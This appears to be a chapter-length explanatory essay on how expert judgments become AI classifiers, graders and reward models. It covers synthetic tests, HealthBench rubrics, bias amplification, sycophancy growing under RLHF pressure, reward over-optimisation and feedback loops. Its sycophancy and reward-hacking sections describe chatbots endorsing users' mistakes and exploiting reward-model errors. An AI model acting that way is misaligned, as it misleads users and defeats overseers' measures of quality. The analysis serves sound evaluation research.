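The 3.7% limit does not cover this problem, because it applies only to benign prompts like those in the test. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real conversations often fell into gray areas. If it included no prompts from people discussing the news, a test with 30,000 synthetic prompts would have missed the problem just as the test with 300 did.

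This is a general weakness of synthetic tests. When the same rules produce both the training and test examples, a subject missing from one set is likely to be missing from the other. A misread rule also goes unnoticed. In the earlier example, a language model that put history questions under the wrong heading in the training data would tend to do the same in the test data, and the classifier would score well for repeating the mistake.

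Expert review can catch some of these errors. Anthropic sent its test results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used the agency's feedback to refine the classifier and repeated the process. This review guards against misread rules because the people who wrote the list could see how Anthropic had applied it, but it would not reveal kinds of conversation missing from the test.

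Anthropic does not say whether the agency's reviewers saw the classifier's scores before forming their own view. If they did, the scores may have influenced them, as GPT-4's suggestions influenced crowdworkers. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from prompts that had already guided earlier rounds of refinement. If so, the figures are probably too favourable.

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of the company's own testers sent to Claude without knowing about the classifier. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, though prompts from professional testers may be easier to recognise than those from someone hiding their purpose. Anthropic has not given detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

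Gault's 2025 WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reported a more basic criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

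Her objection is more about what the classifier prevents than how accurately it labels conversations. A classifier could correctly flag someone's attempt to build a weapon even if the chatbot had no information that would help them. Knowing about the attempt might still be useful, but much less so than keeping dangerous information from spreading.

Secrecy also limits the rules. The agency wrote its list to share with a private company, so it presumably left out any classified warning signs. The classifier may then follow the list perfectly and still miss things the agency's experts would recognise.

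### Rubrics written by doctors and applied by a model

Automated graders can use written rules without a separate training set. Experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks each answer against each criterion.

HealthBench tests chatbots' answers to medical questions against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The physicians gave each criterion points, which are negative for errors and dangerous advice. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could earn (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

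Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising the user to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines, and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns 1 point out of 8, or 12.5%. If the grader overlooks the wrong dose, the score rises to 62.5%.

To check the grader, HealthBench's developers also had physicians judge whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, with two to five physicians judging each case. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and the same range between physicians and the grader, GPT-4.1. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third.

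The model is therefore about as good as another physician at predicting a physician's verdict. That is a modest standard, because pairs of physicians agreed on only about 78% of criteria. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who marked that share as met at random would agree on 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²).

Errors can also differ in how much harm they do even when agreement is equal. If a hundred physicians share the grading, many of their individual biases cancel out, whereas a model that grades everything applies the same bias to every answer.

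Asking experts whether a model's grade looks reasonable is a much easier test than comparing it with a grade they gave independently. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, a 2026 benchmark, reports results from both tests. The correlation between the model's grades and people's was 0.54, close to the agreement between people, but the model's grades were 6.4 percentage points higher on average, and only 40% were within 10 points of the human ones. Yet when the annotators saw the model's grades, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable.

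Rubrics seem to help. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a grader using a rubric correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language model judging answers without one. The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 50 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Rubrics can also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 cases for clinicians, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

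### Why experts disagree about their own rules

Borgohain and Mariathas found that correcting for how strict or lenient each physician is would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Ignoring the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

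Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, with odds 2.55 times as high as in cases without uncertainty. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed no more than usual. Perhaps physicians agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question but fill in missing facts about a patient differently. Adding those facts to the test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in it.

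Rewriting the rules seems less promising, because the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Criteria that called for value judgments produced slightly more disagreement than others.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether language models can repair vague rules by themselves. Five models graded the same answers, and one of them also rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the five disagreed most. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other parts chosen at random. The rewriting did not use human ratings, so Han and Kim could use them to judge the result.

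On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised a measure of agreement between the models by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench, the rewriting did not detectably improve either kind of agreement. The models had settled on a common interpretation of the news rubric that was no closer to the experts' than before. Agreement between several graders is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a rule as its authors meant it.

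### Rules written for another country

Rules can also carry assumptions from the place where experts wrote them. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, replacing details such as foreign emergency numbers and treatment guidelines. Changing names was sometimes not enough. In a case about cough syrup, a rubric that changed only the drug's name would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

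A language model proposed most of the changes, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who had written each part. The reviewers found fault with 14.1% of the criteria that the specialists had left as plain translations and 5.0% of those that used the model's proposals. Here the model helped fill a gap in the experts' rules, though the specialists still had to rewrite some criteria from scratch.

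The researchers then graded the same answers with the translated and the adapted rubrics. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed. The grader's inconsistency accounts for part of this, since 7.3% of verdicts changed when it graded again. But the ranking of the 18 models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and the average score moved by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

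Errors on single criteria evidently largely cancelled out or affected all the models alike. The translated rubric would be good enough for ranking models roughly, but much less suitable for deciding whether a particular answer is safe for a Japanese patient.

### Concrete criteria and overall judgments

Graders agree with experts far more often on some tasks than on others. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare pieces of work from their own fields, such as legal documents or financial analyses, without knowing which came from an AI model. The experts gave an overall preference without using a rubric. The OpenAI researchers then trained a model to make the same comparisons.

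In their measure, two matching verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win or loss scores 0.5. *MKA* (2026) uses a similar measure for professional tasks that AI agents do, but its experts and grader judge whether the work passes each criterion of a rubric.

| Source | What the grader decides | Agreement between grader and experts | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
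| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Whether work passes each criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The gap between the two columns is similar in both rows, but it means something different in each. The experts in the first row often disagree with each other, so much of the grader's disagreement with them may be a matter of opinion. If wins and losses were equally common, a coin flip would score 50%. The grader scores 15.7 points above that and the experts 20.8, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' improvement over chance.

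In the second row, two experts almost never disagree, but the grader differs from an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times as often. Few of those differences can be matters of opinion. In some cases, the grader failed work for lacking particular wording when the experts accepted an equivalent. Such mistakes would look like ordinary disagreement if the criteria were less concrete.

The quality of the work also affects agreement. In *GDPval*, both the experts and the grader agreed most on work by weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The grader, which OpenAI built from GPT-5, matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably.

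*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows HealthBench's method, also found that agreement varied widely between models. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same answers. Their agreement was low in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models on which they agreed most, and in about 28% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A grader's average agreement with experts may therefore not hold for a new model.

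## How acting on the model's scores magnifies a small tilt

Even when a model closely matches the experts' labels, acting on its scores can produce results more lopsided than those labels. People use the scores to make yes-or-no decisions, train another system, or label data for the next model, and each use can magnify a tilt.

Suppose experts flag a certain kind of comment 60% of the time. A filter that also flags 60% of such comments copies their tendency, while one that flags 90% amplifies it. Amplification is measured against the labels, so a system that doesn't amplify can still be unfair. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It showed almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, yet its false alarm rate differed widely between groups of defendants at every realistic threshold.

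### Cut-offs turn a majority into a rule

A classifier that learns the experts' behaviour exactly will give every comment of this kind a score of 0.6. If the system flags everything above 0.5, it flags all of them.

Builders have a good reason to accept this, since flagging every such comment matches a new expert label 60% of the time. Flagging a random 60% of them would preserve the experts' overall rate but match only 52% of labels (0.6² + 0.4²).

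Whether the jump from 60% to 100% does harm depends on why the experts differ. If the comments are harmful and the 40% of labels that say otherwise are careless mistakes, the cut-off removes random error. If 40% of experts think such comments are acceptable, their view no longer has any effect. If the comments are harmless but most experts wrongly label them harmful, the filter makes that mistake every time, whereas an expert picked at random would make it 60% of the time.

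A majority vote magnifies a tilt in the same way before training starts. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which the votes split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If these shares are accurate probabilities, the first option is right for only 60% of questions with this split, but the majority vote picks it every time. A model trained only on the winning answers can't distinguish these questions from unanimous ones.

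Training on vote shares instead of majority labels may not help if the system still outputs only the most likely class. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three classifiers of hateful and offensive posts. On posts where annotators disagreed, the model trained on vote shares did not do significantly better than the one trained on majority labels. The third model predicted each annotator's label separately but then averaged the predictions. About 70% of the three models' predictions on these posts matched the majority label.

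The effect is strongest when the model has little information about each case. If 55% of cases are positive and the features barely separate them from the rest, every probability might fall between 0.51 and 0.59, and the most accurate classifier would label every case positive. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that this can happen even with a minimal tilt in the labels. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found amplification mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict. A photo of a hospital worker, for example, may show clearly that she is a woman but not whether she is a doctor or a nurse.

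Dong, Schein and colleagues measured the effect in a commercial file on 261.5 million American voters (*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, 2024). The file gives each voter a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories, and a label for the most likely one. In North Carolina, where voters can report their own race, the share labelled African American was 28.2% lower than the self-reported share. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and picking the most likely category for the other 11.9.

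The labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, compared with the totals implied by the probabilities. In Hawaii, where Asian is the most common category, the labels overcounted Asian voters instead. Labelling only people whose most likely category had a probability of at least 80% made the bias worse and left many people without a label.

Anyone who needs only totals can avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities. When each person needs a label, Dong and colleagues choose all the labels together so that the totals match the probabilities. For example, two people who are each equally likely to belong to either of two groups may get different labels. This removed the bias from the cut-off with almost no loss of accuracy, but it can't correct wrong probabilities. It would also be awkward in a safety filter, which would have to block one comment and allow another just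 like it.

### How training multiplies a preference for agreement

A cut-off can turn 60% into 100%, but no more. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, the effect of a tilt depends on how hard they train. Shapira and colleagues work out this relationship step by step for answers that endorse a user's false belief.

The training they analyse has two aims: to raise the chatbot's average reward and to keep it close to its starting version. The ideal compromise gives each answer the probability

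new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the optimisation pressure, which sets how much reward counts relative to staying close to the start. Z is the average of the weights e^(β × reward), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot endorses users' mistakes 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time, and raters prefer endorsements by 60 to 40. The reward gap is then 0.41, if all endorsements score alike and so do all corrections. Since e^0.41 is 1.5, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5^β:

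share of endorsements = 0.3 × 1.5^β / (0.3 × 1.5^β + 0.7)

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of mistakes that the chatbot endorses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

At β = 1, a chatbot that started at 50% would end at 60%, matching the raters' tilt. Higher values of β push it past that tilt. At β = 10, the chatbot in the table endorses nearly every mistake, although 40% of the raters' choices went the other way.

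Even a slight tilt grows under enough pressure. In a hypothetical case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain among raters shifts an even split to 53 to 47. By the same formula, a chatbot that started at 50% would reach 77% at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues' general result applies to any trait of an answer, including its length or a confident tone:

change in the trait's share = covariance of the trait with the weight / average weight

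The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to get larger weights than answers without it. In the example at β = 1, endorsements have a weight of 1.5 and corrections a weight of 1, so the average weight is 1.15. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1), or 0.105. Dividing by 1.15 gives 0.09, the rise from 30% to 39%.

The factor 0.3 × 0.7 comes from the mix of answers that the chatbot gives before training. If the chatbot almost always corrects the user at that stage, the factor is close to zero and training has little to amplify. A chatbot that starts by endorsing 1% of mistakes endorses only 7% at β = 5. This protection weakens as β increases, and at β = 10 the chatbot endorses 37%.

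### When the direction reverses

Rewards vary among real endorsements and among real corrections. Under weak optimization pressure, the group with the higher average reward grows, but as the pressure gets strong, the few highest-scoring answers matter most.

Suppose every endorsement gets a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and 1% are excellent and get 3. Endorsements have the higher average reward, and their share rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1. It then falls to 39% at β = 2 and 9% at β = 3, where the rare excellent corrections outweigh everything else. A test at low β could therefore mislead us about the effect of heavier training.

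Counting how often raters prefer endorsements can also mislead. Suppose 90% of endorsements beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% lose 99% of the time. Endorsements still win 54% of all comparisons. But their average reward is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, compared with 0 for corrections. Light training would therefore make endorsements slightly rarer.

Developers can also select for high reward without any training, by having the chatbot write N answers and using the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. If it scores every endorsement of a mistake even slightly above every correction, the selected answer endorses the mistake unless all N answers correct it. If 30% of the chatbot's answers endorse the mistake before selection, the selected answer does so 76% of the time with four answers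 and 99.7% of the time with sixteen.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour endorsements, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, telling the language model to support the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human choices.

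Endorsements had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, the largest of which had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a separate chatbot. As N grew, the chatbot endorsed more mistakes on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsements and fewer on the other prompts. The overall effect on users therefore depends on the mix of prompts. A version of this chatbot that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning endorsed mistakes more often than the version before that training.

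Some of the measured tilt may not be a preference for agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content, and reward models tend to favour confident writing. At least one prompt, which asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, also has no mistake to correct. The best-of-N results are more persuasive because they show that the measured tilt predicts which way a chatbot's behaviour moves.

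### A penalty that depends on a detector

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making endorsements more common is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of endorsements / average weight of corrections)

or zero if the result is negative. In the 60-to-40 example, λ is 0.41 at any pressure, which cancels the reward gap and keeps endorsements at 30%. They prove that, of all the chatbots that endorse mistakes no more often than the starting version, this one is closest to the chatbot that ordinary training would produce. The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains.

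To apply the penalty, developers need to know when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Open agreement is easy to detect, but an answer can also endorse a mistake by leaving out the facts against it. Suppose a detector misses the subtlest 20% of endorsements. At β = 10, the penalty reduces the share of endorsements only from 96% to 84%, and more than nine in ten of the remaining endorsements are subtle ones. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors in this way.

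They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The theory also assumes a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the ideal compromise exactly. Real training meets neither condition, so the percentages for β illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

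### When the score rises and quality does not

In the sycophancy example, the reward model correctly predicts what the raters prefer, and the problem is those preferences. But a reward model trained on limited data also makes errors of its own, and choosing answers with high scores favours the ones it scores too highly. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

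Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer correctly, and the answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a thousand has a true quality of −3 but contains a phrase that causes the model to give the answer a score of 10.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a confusing one | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
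| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

A test on a few hundred random answers would probably miss this fault, or find it once and treat it as unimportant.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and compared the two kinds of score. The large model's score, which served as the true reward, at first rose with the square root of the chatbot's distance from its starting point, and later declined.

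How much optimisation is safe depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves an upper limit for a simplified case:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the distance from the starting chatbot, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. For best-of-N, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

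With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit on the gain is 3.3σ. Choosing from more than about 550 answers can't raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data allows only 37% more improvement.

The paper's experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward the researchers could reach grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. The "true" reward was again a large model's score, so human judgments might follow a different curve.

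*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning using a reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Training also lengthened the answers to around the length limit. The reward was deliberately a poor measure of legal reasoning, so the gap is probably wider than it would be with a carefully built reward model.

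### Fresh labels and cautious scores

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the trained chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the chatbot again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small chatbot and simulated raters. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true reward below zero. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive under similarly heavy optimisation, though some over-optimisation remained and the gains levelled off after three rounds.

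Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's version. Badly over-optimised chatbots often did not recover, even with a better reward model.

Fresh labels correct the reward model's own errors, but not a tilt that the raters share.

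Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust high scores that vary widely between them. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. B has the higher average, but A has the higher minimum, so a cautious developer would choose A. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which this caution substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially with noisy labels. The method is useful because models that score ordinary answers alike can differ sharply on the unusual answers that optimisation produces, but it can't detect a preference for agreement that all the models learned.

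*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer, and lowers the reward where the range is wide. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own new answers. Keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage, however, made it exploit errors in the reward more in the second, although this caution should have made the second stage safer.

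### When a model's labels train the next model

Feedback occurs when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. Each new model can then add to the tilt that the last one passed on. If the training data are new in each round, a simple formula describes what happens:

next tilt = (share of labels made by the model × current tilt) + tilt added by training

The tilt is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's outputs and fresh expert labels. Suppose each round of training adds 2 points to the tilt, perhaps because of a cut-off.

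| Share of labels from experts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 10 |
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | keeps growing |

The tilt rises or falls toward a stable level, which equals the tilt that training adds divided by the experts' share of labels. If a model already has a tilt of 12 points and its builders raise the experts' share to 50%, the next models will have tilts of 8, 6 and 5. If training adds no tilt, any regular supply of expert labels will gradually remove the existing tilt.

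Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove the same limit for a dataset that keeps growing, if the tilt that training adds doesn't increase with the amount of data. With m new human labels and k model-made labels per round, the tilt never exceeds (m + k)/m times the amount that one round of training adds.

How much each round adds to the tilt depends partly on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in healthcare that could show either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new woman a nurse, and the next dataset will contain even more nurses. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities will keep the ratio at two to one, though it will mislabel more photos.

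In one of their experiments, a model labelled the people in photos of activities for which about 70% of the original labels were female. The first model labelled 90% of the people female. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% with 80% model-made labels and 95% with 50%. In a second experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points with 80% model-made labels and 0.3 points with 50%. Its overall accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset had grown tenfold, so rising accuracy doesn't rule out a growing tilt.

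### Recent experiments with self-made labels

Models that label their own training data can lose accuracy quickly. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models learned increasingly large problems from their own labels. On one task, finding the longest run of repeated symbols, the accuracy of labels produced directly fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. When the model combined answers to smaller problems and filtered the results, accuracy stayed above 96%. Combining answers also slowed the decline on a harder task, writing computer commands, but accuracy still fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds.

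Training for longer between rounds can make errors worse, because the model has more opportunity to learn the mistakes in its own labels. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) extended a small set of labels for emotion and emphasis in speech. With 1% of the emphasis data labelled at the start and 50 passes through the data per round, the F1 score of the model's labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes per round gave the most reliable results.

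Checking labels before reusing them also helps. In *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025), a model learned to outline particles in scans, starting with large ones. When the researchers reused all its outlines unchecked, it failed on small particles by the second round. They avoided this by reusing only outlines that had passed a check.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies that it had partly written. After one round, a measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65, while the model's score on a general exam hardly changed. After five rounds, the bias measure reached 1.02, twice its starting value.

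Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual quality measures worsen. Their results support this for the first round, but by the third round the exam score had fallen from 42.1% to 35.5%. The model did keep getting better at predicting its training text, probably because its own writing was easier to predict. Another measure, of how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences, rose at first but ended lower than it began. The study used a single model with half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

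### How much fresh data is enough

Random errors accumulate over repeated rounds of training, but more slowly than consistent ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which each model starts from the errors of the last. If each round adds an independent error of typically 1 point, the total after 100 rounds is typically 10 points, whereas an error of 1 point in the same direction every round would add up to 100.

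Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data solves the problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the original data and adding generated data to it limited the damage. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the outputs stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which performance deteriorated even with a mixture of real and generated data.

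Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that keeping all past data can put a limit on the error, yet still produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. A stable loop may therefore not be worth running. Most of this research concerns generated text and images, so its percentages don't show how many expert labels a classifier needs.

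The experts also have to answer without seeing the model's suggestions, or some of the supposedly fresh labels will repeat its errors.

### One tool as labeller, filter and judge

A loop can also form when many developers rely on the same classifier. Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity, became a standard research tool after its launch in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training text for language models in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

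Many of these researchers turned its scores into yes-or-no labels using thresholds they chose themselves. The developers had scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance that a comment from ordinary traffic was toxic.

The tool's errors could then affect a language model at several stages. An early version of the tool scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If developers use such a score to filter training text, the language model will see fewer harmless sentences about gay people. If they also use the tool to grade the model, the model will get a better toxicity score if it avoids the subject.

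Updates to the tool also changed evaluation results. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Google is closing the tool at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to score new text with it.

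## Checking the model against what the experts think

Fresh expert labels keep a retrained model from drifting, and they are the most direct way to check whether it judges as the experts would. But a label records only what an expert marked on one occasion, so to measure the model's fidelity to the experts, a builder has to know whether the labels reflect views the experts actually hold.

### Labels that change on a second look

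Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that someone with a real preference should give the same thing about the same score each time. They looked for exceptions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In 44 cases, a person gave the same answer from the same chatbot scores that differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching at both 89 and 15.

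The researchers sorted these cases by hand. In 25 of them, they thought the annotator had no view to record, as with the greeting. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one annotator gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

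The 44 cases show inconsistent scoring but not how common it is, because the paper does not report how many identical repeats got similar scores. Its broader figures for PRISM conflict. The main text reports that scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs with similar prompts, while an appendix gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs. More than half of the inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure involved different answers, which may have deserved different scores.

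Testing the effect of wording is more informative. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in this dataset that made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by over 30 |
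|---|---|---|---|
| A question about Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Many people changed their ratings for the app, but the changes cancelled out. The average rating for the reactor fell by 15 points, so the wording produced a shared error that adding annotators would not remove. However, these results come from only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

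Removing the less consistent half of the annotators appears to change about 11% of majority verdicts, rather than the 18.6% claimed. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were counted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones were. The 18.6% is probably the sum of the two.

The measure of consistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who told them apart could look inconsistent, while someone who rated everything about self-harm as dangerous would look consistent. That might be why the "consistent" annotators' ratings averaged 13 points higher.

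### Repeats, reasons and discussion

The cheapest way to check whether people's views are stable is to ask them again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's cases, with at least 20 other cases in between so that people don't answer from memory. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Each person needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. A fuller check, which repeats 20% to 30% of cases after a week or two and also varies the wording, raises the cost by at least half.

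Repeated judgments can also be used to estimate the highest agreement any model could reach with the expert's labels. Suppose an expert gives the same yes-or-no answer twice on 90% of cases. If the changes come from independent slips, where the expert departs from their settled view, about 5% of the labels are slips, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.90. A model that always predicted the expert's settled view would match only about 95% of the labels.

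Asking experts for a short reason with each label can reveal misunderstandings that repeating the question would miss, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will do so both times. If one doctor writes "gives the right dose" and another writes "kind and reassuring", they are judging different things, and clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement. These reasons are imperfect evidence because people can think of them after choosing a label. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reach their judgments.

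Discussion can help experts reach a more considered view, but it can also lead them to defer to the most confident person in the room. To tell which happened, builders can record each expert's answer before the discussion, the reasons the others gave, and a private answer afterwards. They can also reduce the pressure to conform by hiding who gave each label and reason, as Chew and colleagues did in their review.

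### Agreement between experts as a yardstick

Whether 82% agreement between a model and an expert is good depends on how often experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert gives the group's considered answer 90% of the time and makes errors independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that also agrees with each expert 82% of the time is about as accurate as one of them. A model that always gave the group's considered answer would agree with each expert 90% of the time, so a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

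A majority vote of five experts contains less random error than one expert's label, so a model can match the majority more often than two experts match each other without being better than either expert. A fairer test is to leave out one expert and compare both that expert and the model with the majority of the others, then repeat this for each expert. Builders should use the same cases throughout, because agreement depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. In the PluriHarms data, people disagreed more about moderately and fairly harmful prompts than about harmless ones.

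*Metric Match* (2026) lists several measures that researchers use to compare language-model judges with people, including rank correlations. A rank correlation can be perfect even if the model scores every answer 10 points too high, so the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' is worth reporting too.

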